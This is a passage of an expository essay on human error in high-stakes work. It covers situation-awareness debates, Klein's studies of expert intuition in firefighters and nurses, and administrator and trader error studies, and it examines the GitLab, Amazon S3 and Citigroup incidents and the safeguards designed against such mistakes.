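Critics think a loss of situation awareness is only a judgment made in hindsight. If an administrator restarts the wrong server, an investigator can blame a loss of situation awareness, but the only evidence for the loss may be the restart itself. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warned early on that the concept could become "the cause of itself". Flach accepted the concept as a description of something worth studying, but not as a cause.

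Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, extended this criticism to common-sense explanations they called folk models. They argued that such a model replaces one label with another instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency to trust automation too much, but they made the same argument against loss of situation awareness, as Carsten and Vanderhaegen report. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to concentrate on characteristics of performance rather than inferred states of mind. For the restart, that might mean recording whether the administrator displayed the machine's name and listed its connections before typing the command.

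Dekker's *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015) adds a moral objection. It describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in an accident that killed two people. Dekker regards such a loss as only the difference between what the operator knew then and what the investigator knows now. An investigator can always find such a difference, so the accused has no real defence against the charge.

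Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that many experiments support the concept of situation awareness. They argued that it is distinct from performance, that researchers can measure it through behavior, physiology and people's own ratings, and that claims about it are falsifiable. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley argues that critics of the three-level model misread it. According to Carsten and Vanderhaegen, Endsley also denies that using the concept means blaming the operator.

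The dispute is largely about whether researchers can measure awareness separately from performance. In principle they can, because an administrator with no idea which machine a window controls may restart the right one by luck, and one who knows everything relevant may still press the wrong key. An experimenter could freeze a simulation, ask 50 administrators which machine they are on, and then let them continue. If those who answered wrongly restarted the wrong server no more often than the others, poor awareness would be a bad explanation of the error. Because the explanation could fail this test, it is not circular, and Parasuraman and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point.

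Their reply is a much weaker defense of studies of incident reports. Schulz's raters began with the critical action in each report and then judged whether inadequate awareness had contributed to it. They found awareness errors in 81.5% of reports but had no uneventful cases for comparison, so the figure doesn't measure how much such errors raise the risk. Jones and Endsley's figures have the same limit. They are useful for sorting errors by the kind of information that was missing, but they are weak evidence about causes.

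Salmon, Walker and Stanton, whose position Carsten and Vanderhaegen summarize, accept much of Dekker's argument but would keep the concept of situation awareness. They propose studying it across all the people and equipment in a system instead of treating it as something inside one person's head. This approach suits computer operations, where no single administrator knows everything that depends on a server. At GitLab, the colleague who understood the copying tool was away on the night of the deletion. After a bad restart of app-3, investigators taking this approach would ask who or what in the company had the information that the server was handling payments, and why that information didn't reach the administrator in time.

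## How experts recognize danger from cues

Endsley's three levels describe what an operator needs to know before acting, but not how some people can tell within seconds that a situation is dangerous, often before they can say why. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein began studying this in fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at the scene of a fire. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), the first chief warned Klein that the interview would be short. "I don't make decisions," said the chief, who claimed just to follow protocol.

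*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, about 32 difficult incidents. Klein's team had expected commanders in a hurry to narrow their choice to two options and compare them. Each officer told the story of an incident from start to finish. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and asked what the officer had known at each point, what else they could have done, and how they had chosen what to do. The interviews covered 156 decision points, and the officers had made 78% of these decisions in less than a minute.

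| How the officer reached the decision | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized a familiar kind of situation | 10 | 117 |
| Compared two or more options | 8 | 10 |
| Devised a new option | 4 | 7 |

Altogether the officers made 127 decisions (81%) by recognition and compared options in fewer than 12%. (Klein and colleagues count 18 comparisons in one place and 16 in another, which makes little difference.)

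The table lists the pumping-station fire separately because it was unlike the others. A huge oil tank had ruptured and ignited in midwinter, and the local fire chiefs had never seen anything like it. They recognized what to do at 10 of 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 elsewhere. The fire burned for a week, until the chiefs brought in consultants who knew fires of that size and saw immediately how to fight it. The chiefs also had more time and decided as a group, which may explain part of the difference, but the result fits the idea that recognition depends on having met similar cases.

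### The recognition-primed decision

A recognition-primed decision is a choice made by matching a situation to a familiar pattern and mentally testing the first action that comes to mind. It has three steps:

1. The commander recognizes the situation as typical of some kind, such as a fire in the basement of an apartment building. The pattern usually comes from many similar fires that have merged in memory. The interviewers found only three cases in which an officer had relied on one particular memory.
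2. The pattern tells the commander which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what people normally do. It may also include a second action to try if the first won't work.
3. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action. If it seems to work, they go ahead. Otherwise they alter it, or drop it and try the next one.

In one case, a semiconscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a highway sign, with two firefighters holding on to her. In less than a minute, the commander considered three devices in turn for securing her. The first was the standard rescue harness, which straps on from the front. The commander imagined the crew turning her over and saw that this would endanger everyone, and that attaching the harness from behind would strain her back. The second, also a standard device, had the same drawback. The third was a ladder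 belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder and which would fasten from behind with one buckle.

But the belt is meant to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped through it and fell. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realized afterwards that a plain rope would have been better, but it had never come to mind because firefighters no longer thought of ropes as rescue tools.

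A mental test can reveal only the problems in the person's picture of the situation, which is a serious limitation for destructive commands. If GitLab's engineer had imagined the deletion before running it, they would presumably have pictured an empty standby filling with fresh data. The plan would have passed the test because the engineer had the wrong machine in mind.

### How a violated expectation becomes a feeling

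Experts also know what to expect from a familiar pattern, so they can notice when a situation doesn't fit it. At a fire in a plastics factory, the commander knew that if the hoses were reaching the seat of the fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so the commander concluded that the fire was burning further inside.

Unlike that commander, an officer in another case could not explain the expectation. The officer had led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the seat of the fire, but it had less effect than expected. The house was also becoming very hot and very quiet. The officer had no idea what was going on but ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think the cue was a mismatch between the heat, the noise and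 the effect of the water, which go together in a typical house fire. The officer presumably compared the scene with that pattern unconsciously and noticed only a feeling that something was wrong.

A novice might have felt the same heat and found the quiet reassuring. In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) argue against earlier accounts in which people become concerned once enough discrepancies have piled up. Those accounts did not fit the real incidents they reviewed, partly because the cues were subtle and depended on context. In a talk about that paper, also titled *Problem Detection*, the engineer Allspaw (2018) applied its ideas to software operations. Suppose that clearing a scratch folder normally takes a second, and today the command has been running for twenty. An administrator who has done it many times will be alarmed, while a newcomer will just wait.

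Only three of the 156 decision points involved a mismatch like this. These cases help explain the feeling, but they are too few to show how often it warns experts of danger or how often danger comes without it.

### What neonatal nurses noticed

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the nurses at first couldn't describe how they did it, but named a range of cues and patterns when interviewers took them through specific incidents. Some of these cues and patterns had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital.

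Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same interview method to study necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel infection that killed 20 to 40% of the babies who developed it. The 19 nurses' cues fell into three groups:

- Early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly, traces of blood in the stool, visible loops of bowel and vomiting.
- Signs of infection, such as a change in color or activity, more pauses in breathing, an unstable temperature, or simply the look of the baby.
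- Late signs, such as a hard or discolored abdomen, no bowel sounds, and obvious blood in the stool.

Nearly every early sign has an innocent explanation when it occurs alone, so a nurse who saw one or two early gut signs would check the baby's chart and watch for more. If two or more occurred together with signs of infection, the nurse would usually alert a doctor or the nurse in charge, who could stop the baby's feeds. A nurse who saw any late sign would call a doctor at once. The textbooks included the common signs, but often listed them without separating early from late, and most covered little beyond the abdomen.

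Militello expected the 14 highly experienced nurses to use different strategies from the five with less experience, but found few differences. Militello suggests that two years on the job may be enough to learn the pattern, but with only five nurses in the less experienced group, the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

Neither study measured how many sick babies the nurses missed. *Clinician observation of physiological trend monitoring to identify late-onset sepsis* describes a more direct test, in which clinicians judged from graphs of babies' vital signs which babies had developed sepsis, a severe infection. They typically classified 67% of the recordings correctly, recognizing 53% of the babies with sepsis and correctly identifying 80% of those without it. At those rates, if 100 babies in a group of 1,000 had sepsis, clinicians would miss 47 of them and raise 180 false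 alarms. Advanced neonatal nurse practitioners did best. The graphs did not show the babies' color, movement or general appearance, so these rates probably understate how well nurses can recognize sepsis at the bedside.

A better test of whether the cues are useful would be to teach them to other people. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) describes a program that used interviews with clinicians to train pediatricians to recognize sepsis. Militello, who helped develop the program, reports that both recognition and patient outcomes improved.

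### How far to trust the interviews

People who describe an incident in an interview already know how it ended. An officer who evacuates a house will remember it if the floor collapses but may well forget it if nothing happens. Interviews therefore probably make hunches look more reliable than they are. Militello partly addressed this by also asking the nurses about a suspicion that had turned out wrong and a case they had missed.

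Observing experts at work avoids relying on their memories, but it can still be hard to verify that they were right. *Implementing Evidence‐Based Practice in Critical Care Nursing* describes an observed case in which a clinician stepped in early because a patient looked unusually drowsy and pale after an operation, despite normal warning scores. According to the paper, the intervention prevented a deterioration, but nobody can know whether the patient would have got worse without it.

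The fireground count is also weak because the coding was largely inference, and nobody formally measured how well the coders agreed. The officers rarely saw themselves as choosing between options, so the interviewers had to look for the alternatives, sometimes by asking what a foolish novice might have considered. If an officer weighed two options for half a second and then forgot one, the decision would probably have been coded as recognition. Klein and colleagues do not present the data as firm evidence for their model.

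The choice of incidents probably doesn't explain the result, however. Difficult incidents should give commanders more to deliberate about, and the interviewers looked for signs of deliberation first. It seems fairly safe to conclude that experienced commanders seldom compare options consciously, but the 81% figure is much less certain.

Later experiments tested the claim that an expert's first idea tends to be a good one. In 1995 Klein and others asked chess players to think aloud about positions, and found that the first moves the players considered were much better than moves picked at random. In 2003 Johnson and Raab showed handball players scenes from games and asked what the player with the ball could do. The options they thought of first tended to be better than later ones. These results support the model as an account of how people find a good action. The experiments didn't test whether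 people notice danger, because the participants knew they had a problem to solve, while an administrator about to run a familiar command often doesn't know there is one.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of a career documenting the failures of intuition, while Klein mostly studied its successes. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition:

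- The environment has to be regular. There must be stable relationships between cues the person could observe and what happens next, or between those cues and the results of possible actions.
- The person must have had enough practice to learn those relationships, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Feeling confident satisfies neither condition. As an army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure how each would turn out, but the training school's results showed that these assessments were almost worthless. Confidence can be informative. The clinicians who judged the graphs of babies' vital signs were right 82% of the time when they felt very confident. But someone has to compare confidence with outcomes before anyone can rely on it.

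Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which infected the patients and made the predictions come true.

Only some clinical tasks meet the two conditions. A baby with an infection is likely to show early signs, and a nurse often finds out fairly soon whether a suspicion was right. Predicting behavior is much harder, and clinicians tend to be inconsistent at tasks with weak cues. In a 1970 study, Goldberg built statistical models of how each of 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same rule every time.

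Traders fail the first condition when they predict the price of a stock. Kahneman and Klein argue that if public information could reliably predict the price, the price would already reflect it. Noticing that an order is a thousand times too large is a different task, because a trader's usual order sizes are fairly stable and three extra zeros are visible on the screen. A trader could therefore be bad at predicting prices but good at spotting mistyped orders, or the reverse.

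Kahneman and Klein don't discuss system administrators, whose environment is very regular in that a command does the same thing whenever the machine is in the same state. But much of that state is hidden, and it can change without warning, as when a standby database takes over as the primary. The speed of feedback also varies. An administrator who mistypes a folder's name usually gets an error message at once, but one who deletes the wrong backup may not find out until somebody needs it.

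### Why rare commands are hard to learn from

At the error rate assumed earlier, a single administrator would issue a wrong irreversible command, such as deleting a live database, only once or twice in a career. A fire commander, by contrast, can learn from hundreds of house fires. Correct commands mostly give the administrator practice in issuing them, and very little in noticing a wrong one.

Kahneman and Klein think that fire commanders also learn from fires they have only imagined or talked about. A single memory can be enough to alert them to danger. One officer saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another billboard that had collapsed, and ordered the crowd back. An account of an accident like GitLab's might give administrators a similar memory, and a practice system would let them delete the wrong database without harm.

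### When experience makes things worse

Experienced people can still fail because the work has become routine. Kahneman and Klein point out that algorithms beat people in very unpredictable environments and also in highly predictable ones, where people nearly always get the task right but occasionally lapse in attention. An administrator who has typed the same deletion a thousand times works at Rasmussen's skill-based level and is unlikely to pause and imagine the result, the one step of a recognition-primed decision that might have exposed a problem.

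Expectations can also draw attention away from danger. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) used 25 studies of how often pilots miss unexpected events to test a model of attention. In the model, whether a pilot notices an event depends on how conspicuous it is, how much the pilot expects it, how much effort it takes to look, and how valuable the information is. Under this model, people are more likely to miss an inconspicuous warning in a place where nothing has ever gone wrong, which would help explain why they overlook the machine's name in a terminal window.

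Experts may also give too little weight to cues that others notice. At the plastics factory, the commander first thought the fire was simple and didn't know that the building had a much larger wing at the back. A captain on the roof reported that the fire there was getting out of hand and the roof was becoming dangerous. The two were not used to working together, and the captain felt that the commander wasn't taking the report seriously. The captain had to climb down and repeat it face to face before the commander reconsidered.

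## System administrators at the command line

Researchers can give administrators a realistic system that is safe to break, which they can't do with fire commanders or nurses. In *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services*, Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues (2004) built an online auction service modeled on eBay and asked 21 volunteers to look after it. Their study probably provides the best controlled evidence on how administrators make mistakes.

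The service ran on eight machines. Two web servers received customers' requests and passed them to five application servers, which got their data from a single database. A program imitating customers sent 200 requests per second, about 35% of what the service could handle. The volunteers had a diagram, written instructions and a live graph of how many requests the service was answering. In some runs they did planned maintenance, such as adding an application server or moving the database to a faster machine. In others the experimenters broke something, and the volunteer had to find and repair the fault.

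The volunteers made 42 errors in 43 runs. (Nagaraja and colleagues call all of them mistakes, but many were slips or lapses in the sense used here.) They misconfigured something 24 times and restarted a program incorrectly 14 times. Nineteen of the errors immediately reduced the number of requests the service answered. *Human-Aware Computer System Design*, a later paper by the same team (Bianchini, Martin and colleagues), reports that a run took an hour and 45 minutes on average, so the volunteers made roughly one error in that much work. A baseline needs the error rate per opportunity, which can't be calculated from either paper because neither counts the risky commands that went right. The team recorded every command, so in principle someone could count them.

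### Noticing an error and finding its cause

To bring a new application server into use, a volunteer had to enter its details in the web servers' configuration file and add its name to a list on the last line. Three novices forgot to add the name. The new server started properly, but the web servers never sent it a request. The service had capacity to spare, so the graph didn't change. The novices could have found the mistake in the log files, but they either didn't look at them or looked at the wrong ones.

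In another lapse, one expert and one novice started the application server's software without the administrator privileges it needed. The expert tried several times without cleaning up after the earlier attempts, and the software stopped running without any message. A separate program on the same machine still reported that the machine was available, so the web servers kept sending it requests it couldn't answer. Throughput fell substantially, and the two volunteers took 22 minutes on average to correct the error.

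The graph made a sharp fall hard to miss, but it didn't show the cause. One novice introduced a syntax error into the configuration file, saw the service stop, searched for ten minutes and gave up. An expert and another novice left two servers in the file with the same name, which cut throughput by 50% or 90%, depending on whether it affected one web server or both. They gave up after about 20 minutes, and the experimenters had to show them the error. People can notice a problem at once and still be unable to stop the harm because they don't know which of their actions caused it.

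Here too, people confused things that looked alike. Each web server machine had two copies of the same software, and on four occasions a volunteer started the wrong copy, which is close to a mode error.

Some errors did no harm but would have made a later command dangerous. Two experts and one intermediate upgraded a web server but left the new version reading its pages from the old version's folder. The site worked, but an administrator who later deleted the old version would have deleted the pages too. The deletion would have seemed like sensible cleanup, done with the right command on the right machine.

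### Why the experts did no better

The five experts made errors in a large share of their runs. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the experts having done most of the hardest tasks. Only experts, four of them, attempted the disk fault, in which the database's disk kept timing out. One found the fault in 34 minutes, but the other three had not found it after an average of two hours. Two of those three had read log messages reporting the disk's malfunction and ignored them. Other volunteers followed log messages too literally. When a message suggested raising a limit on connections, for example, some just raised it.

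The text of the paper gives a breakdown by expertise only for the 14 errors that the team's own safeguard would have missed. Experts made six of these, intermediates four and novices four. The experts took part in 14 runs, the intermediates in 12 and the novices in 17, so the experts had the highest rate per run. Because the tasks differed and there were only five experts, these figures can't show whether experience helps on equally difficult tasks, but the experts' error rate was still well above zero.

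The experiment has other limitations, most of which Bianchini and colleagues list. Fourteen of the volunteers were graduate students, the tasks were fairly simple, nobody was under much stress, and the volunteers lacked the monitoring tools that a real company would have. Familiarity with the system would presumably have lowered the error rate, while stress and harder tasks would have raised it. The software is more than twenty years old, and administrators now automate much of this work. The biggest limitation for understanding high-consequence actions is that none of the 42 errors destroyed any data.

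### How often errors become outages

Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003), in *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, studied failures at three large, unnamed commercial services. Operator error was the leading cause of failures that users could notice at two of the three. Nagaraja and colleagues put the operators' share at 19% to 36%, depending on the service.

Hardware and software failed more often than operators did, but these services kept spare machines, so users seldom noticed when one broke. Spare machines give little protection against operator errors, because an operator often edits a file that controls all or much of the service, and a mistake there can stop the spares too. Operator errors also often took much longer to repair than other failures.

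Most of the operator errors in the records happened during normal maintenance rather than while someone was fixing another problem. In one case, an operator accidentally shut down three of a group's six servers by running the same shutdown command on each in turn. The servers had no remote power control, so someone had to travel to the site and restart them by hand.

Oppenheimer and colleagues also lost some of their own data when an operator erased a backup. They were studying one service's database of problem reports, which the service kept on one machine and copied to a second every night. The tape backup had not run for a year and a half, but the staff considered fixing it a low priority because they had the second copy. One night the disk with the main copy failed. Later that evening, before anyone had noticed the failure, an operator wiped and reinstalled the second machine, which held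 the only other current copy.

The same command would have been harmless that morning. Oppenheimer and colleagues count running it as an understandable operator error, but ask whether it was an error at all if the operator couldn't have known about the disk. In Endsley's terms, perception failed because nobody had been told about the disk. A system that hides failures from its users can also hide them from its operators, who then don't know they have only one copy left.

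### Keeping track of the system

Surveys are a poor way to learn how administrators keep track of what they are working on. Haber found in *Sensemaking Sysadmins* that administrators did not always accurately remember how they had spent their time or which tools they had used. He was part of an IBM group that watched and filmed administrators at work. *Design Guidelines for System Administration Tools Developed through Ethnographic Field Studies*, by Haber and Bailey, describes what the group saw over 16 visits to six sites.

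One database administrator, referred to as Christine, managed a database of 25,000 tables with similar eight-letter names. She always copied a table's name from the written instructions for the task instead of typing it. Before a big change she might spend a week practicing on three test systems, each more realistic than the last. Administrators also scrolled back through the terminal window to see which steps they had completed and what each had produced. For especially risky commands, Christine and a more experienced colleague sat at one keyboard and asked each other "are you sure?" several times before going ahead.

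Copying a name prevents typing errors, but a person can still copy the wrong name. Christine once stopped the wrong database process because each entry in the list wrapped over several lines, and she took the identifying number from the wrong entry. Practicing on test systems also leaves room for mistakes, because administrators often edited a script to move it from one machine to the next, and each edit could introduce an error.

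The group also saw an administrator catch her own error in time. She meant to schedule a backup that would leave the database running, but activated a neighboring line in the schedule, which would run a backup that shut it down. The two commands differed by one letter, and she had just been discussing the other kind of backup with a colleague. She suddenly realized her mistake just after saving the file, which is how people usually catch slips. She had set the command to start a minute later, so she had time to remove it. She told the researchers that she usually allowed more than a minute, to leave time to catch such mistakes.

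Colleagues are less able to help when they see only what the first person reports. *Collaboration in System Administration* describes how George was connecting a new web server to a server behind a company's firewall. He had misunderstood which direction of traffic a setting controlled, and had chosen a value that the firewall blocked. For two and a half hours he worked with a system architect, technical support and one of the software's developers, among others. None of them could get into the system, so they relied on George to run commands and report the results, and he misread some of those results in line with his misunderstanding. A colleague called Ted found the error when he went back to his own office and looked at the system himself. His was the only independent check, because everyone else's information had come through George. George accepted the correction only after Ted argued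 with him.

### GitLab, January 2017

GitLab's engineer mistook the primary database, db1, for the standby, db2. The engineer could have caught the mistake from the machine's name, but the full names, db1.cluster.gitlab.com and db2.cluster.gitlab.com, differ by only one character.

The evening's work also made the two machines easy to confuse. When db2 failed to copy, it reported a problem with a setting on db1, so the same engineer changed that setting on db1. The database there then failed to restart until the engineer lowered another setting. Neither of GitLab's accounts explains how the engineer came to type the deletion on db1, but moving between the two machines within the hour is a likely reason. GitLab's first notice adds that the engineer had planned to stop work at around 11 p.m. local time but had stayed because of the copying problem, and was becoming frustrated.

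The engineer planned to clear out leftover files, but a second cue suggested there were none. According to GitLab's postmortem, the copying tool normally prints an error if it finds any, and it hadn't printed one. The engineer wasn't sure what was going on and decided to clear the directory anyway.

It isn't clear what made the engineer notice. The directory on db2 was already empty, and removing an empty directory is almost instant, so a command still running after a second would have been a good reason for suspicion.

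Several safeguards failed at once. The standby could not take over because the engineers had already wiped it. GitLab had not turned on disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed its other backups were enough. The last scheduled snapshot of the database was almost 24 hours old, so the chance snapshot from that afternoon saved most of a day's data. That copy was stored on cheap, slow disks, which is why restoring it took so long.

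Afterwards GitLab began taking hourly snapshots. It focused on recovery and on making each machine's identity obvious, rather than on preventing engineers from running certain commands. It argued that a safer delete command would protect against only one way of losing data. These priorities are reasonable, but a tool that refused to delete the current primary machine's data directory would have prevented this error and would rarely get in anyone's way.

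### Amazon, February 2017

Four weeks later, an error at Amazon disrupted many websites and applications. S3 is the file storage service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and many other companies and AWS services depend on it. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the S3 team was investigating a slow billing system. At 9:37 a.m., an authorized team member followed an established procedure and ran a command to remove a few servers that the billing process used. One of the inputs was wrong, so the command removed many more servers than intended.

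The operator presumably believed that the command would remove only those few servers. AWS's account describes a slip, but it would be a mistake if the operator had misread the procedure. AWS mentions only one cue, the input itself. It doesn't say whether the tool displayed how many servers it was about to remove, or when the operator noticed the error.

The extra servers supported two other parts of S3, the index that records where every stored file is and the system that assigns space to new files. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a complete restart, which the team had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown much larger since then, and the restart and safety checks took longer than expected. The service was back to normal at 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the command. For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update its public status page because the software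 for updating it depended on S3.

S3's designers had planned for the loss of many servers, but the tool let one command remove too many too quickly. AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly, which gives people time to notice an error while it is still small. The tool now also blocks any removal that would take a part of the system below its minimum capacity. This block works regardless of what the operator intended, because practically nobody has a good reason to go below the minimum. An operator could still remove the wrong servers, as long as enough remained.

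The auction experiment shows the same strength and limit on a small scale. The newer web server software checked its configuration file before starting and would not start if it found invalid instructions, which caught three errors. It still accepted instructions that were valid but wrong, such as those pointing to the old version's folder.

### Validation before exposure

Nagaraja and colleagues proposed letting administrators make their errors where customers can't see them. Their prototype works as follows:

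1. The administrator moves the machine that needs work out of the live service and into an isolated part of the same network.
2. The administrator does the work there exactly as on the live system.
3. The prototype surrounds the machine with stand-ins for the rest of the service and sends it real customer requests, either recorded earlier or copied from the live traffic.
4. It compares the machine's answers with those of a machine known to work.
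5. If they match, the administrator moves the machine back into the live service without changing its configuration.

With ordinary testing on a separate copy, the administrator has to repeat a successful change on the live system, where it can still go wrong. Nagaraja and colleagues estimate that such testing would have caught 17 of the 42 errors, while their prototype would have caught 28.

To get the figure of 28, the team turned 40 of the errors into scripts and ran them again with validation in place, which caught 26. They couldn't reproduce the other two errors but assumed validation would have caught them, because they resembled errors it did catch. Validation was much better at finding errors with an immediate effect (22 of 29) than those that would have caused trouble later (4 of 11). It caught those four only by testing a new server together with each web server that had to be configured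 to use it.

The team also tried the prototype with seven graduate students in eight new runs. The students made nine errors, and validation caught six. One student tried to start a web server that still had its default settings, and validation kept the server away from customers. But as with the graph, the warning didn't identify the problem, and the student gave up after 35 minutes without finding it.

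Validation would probably not have helped at GitLab. The prototype didn't cover databases, whose contents are hard to copy, and it couldn't intercept a command that someone typed on a live machine by accident. Many of the errors it missed in the replay were also actions on running systems, such as unnecessary restarts. Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge that someone trying to end an outage may have no time to validate anything. Of the 51 database administrators who answered the team's survey, only 16% tested their actions on an exact replica of the live system.

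### Undo and typed confirmation

Undo returns a system to an earlier state after an error, which reduces the harm but doesn't make the error less likely. The computer scientists Aaron Brown and David Patterson built it into an email service, and Brown tested it with human operators. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that, with undo alone, customers would have felt every error in their experiment that had an immediate effect. Undo also helps only if someone notices the error. One novice in the experiment installed the database on the slower of two disks and never realized it, so the novice would have had no reason to use undo.

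Undo also works only if the system has saved the earlier state. GitLab's snapshot served as an undo, but it was six hours old and took most of a day to restore. With hourly snapshots, GitLab would have lost at most about an hour of data, even if the engineer had been just as careless about the machine's name.

Some tools ask operators to type the name of whatever they are about to delete. Whether this prevents a mistake can depend on whether the prompt displays the name. GitLab's engineer would presumably have typed "db2" if asked to supply the machine's name from memory, and a tool running on db1 could have refused to continue. A prompt that asks the engineer to type "db1" offers another chance to notice the mistake, but a tired person can copy three characters without thinking. An administrator like Christine, who pastes every name out of habit, might not even read the name.

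The evidence for typed confirmation is much weaker than for validation. Bianchini and colleagues planned to add "inertia" to certain operations, making them deliberately slower or harder to carry out, but report no test of this. Typing a name might not have helped at Amazon, where the command removed more servers than intended. A prompt suited to that error would ask the operator how many servers they expected to remove, and stop the command if it was about to remove more.

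## Traders, mistyped orders and pre-trade controls

A trader's order, like Amazon's server command, can be correct except for one number, and reversing it can be expensive. A trader who sells shares by mistake normally has to buy them back at the current price, which the mistaken sale itself may have moved. Banks and exchanges therefore check orders automatically before they reach the market. Some of the best public evidence on how those checks perform comes from an error at Citigroup that two British regulators reconstructed almost minute by minute.

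### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

That morning a client asked to sell futures on a world share index, which would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices. To offset part of the risk, a trader at the bank's London-based subsidiary tried to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. A tool for working out the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered it directly into the order system. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, the screen had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader mistakenly typed 58 million into the quantity field. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

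The trader did check the result. A field next to the quantity normally shows the basket's value, calculated by multiplying the quantity by the index price. But the price feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million, and the minus sign presumably looked natural for a sale. Other fields on the screen displayed the true value, but the trader looked only at this one.

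At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, reports that 65 of the warnings came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest from soft blocks, which a trader can override. The pop-up had one button to cancel everything and another to override the soft warnings, and the trader overrode them without scrolling down.

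The most relevant warning, at the bottom of the list, came from a soft limit of $100 million on the value of a whole basket. The limit needed the same missing price data, so the warning displayed a message that the value could not be found. The trader's own check and the warning that should have backed it up both depended on one price feed, so both failed when it broke.

Traders also had reasons to take the pop-up lightly. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader said that this kind of warning often appeared because of data problems, and people pay less attention to warnings that are usually irrelevant. An internal audit that year found that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks in this system.

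The hard blocks applied to each stock separately and stopped any order worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. They removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final confirmation box then displayed the correct value of the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion, but the trader only had to click OK to proceed, and did so. Requiring the trader to enter the expected total, like the prompt suggested earlier for Amazon's tool, could have stopped the order.

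The orders went to an algorithm that splits a large order into small pieces and spreads them over the day. The FCA gives these figures for what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Received by the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
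| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available to sell at cancellation | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, from all but one of the 284 stocks.

Most of the suspensions came from a limit on how fast the algorithm could send messages. Another control, which suspended a stock once its price had moved 15% since the order arrived, stopped only eight orders. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error.

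Staff were also supposed to monitor these orders, but the team that normally did so was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not escalate any of them. Its staff were phoning other trading desks and reading newswires to find out why European markets were falling. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

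At 09:07 the trader opened the bank's risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's deal, and noticed a different problem. The system should have shown a position of $1.075 billion that would gain if shares rose, but it showed one of $800 million that would gain if they fell, and the figure was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order screen, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. Selling had gone on for about ten minutes before the trader noticed, and it continued for up to three and a half minutes more. If the $800 million was what the algorithm had sold so far, it sold another $600 million while the trader was finding the error and trying to cancel the order.

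Citigroup lost $48 million on the shares, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. An index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes.

The mistake could have done far more damage, but the algorithm sold less than 1% of what it received, partly because of the suspensions and partly because it was working slowly. Banks use such algorithms to avoid moving the price, but the slow selling also gave the trader time to notice the mistake. Amazon now removes servers more slowly, which gives its operators time in the same way. However, slicing the gigantic order presumably also made the mistake harder for exchanges to catch, because they check the size of each order they receive and the small slices would have looked ordinary.

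### How pre-trade controls work

A pre-trade control compares an order with a limit before the order reaches the exchange. Firms usually combine several kinds:

- A price collar rejects an order if its price is too far from a reference, such as the last trade. With a 10% collar and a share trading at $50, an order to sell at $5 would fail. An order for far too many shares at $50 would pass.
- A maximum order value multiplies price by quantity and rejects anything above a set amount. It can apply to one stock or to a whole basket.
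- A maximum quantity counts only shares. It catches fewer kinds of error, but it still works when price data are missing.
- A volume limit compares the order with the number of shares that normally change hands in a day. An order worth $3 million may be trivial for a large company and absurd for a small one.
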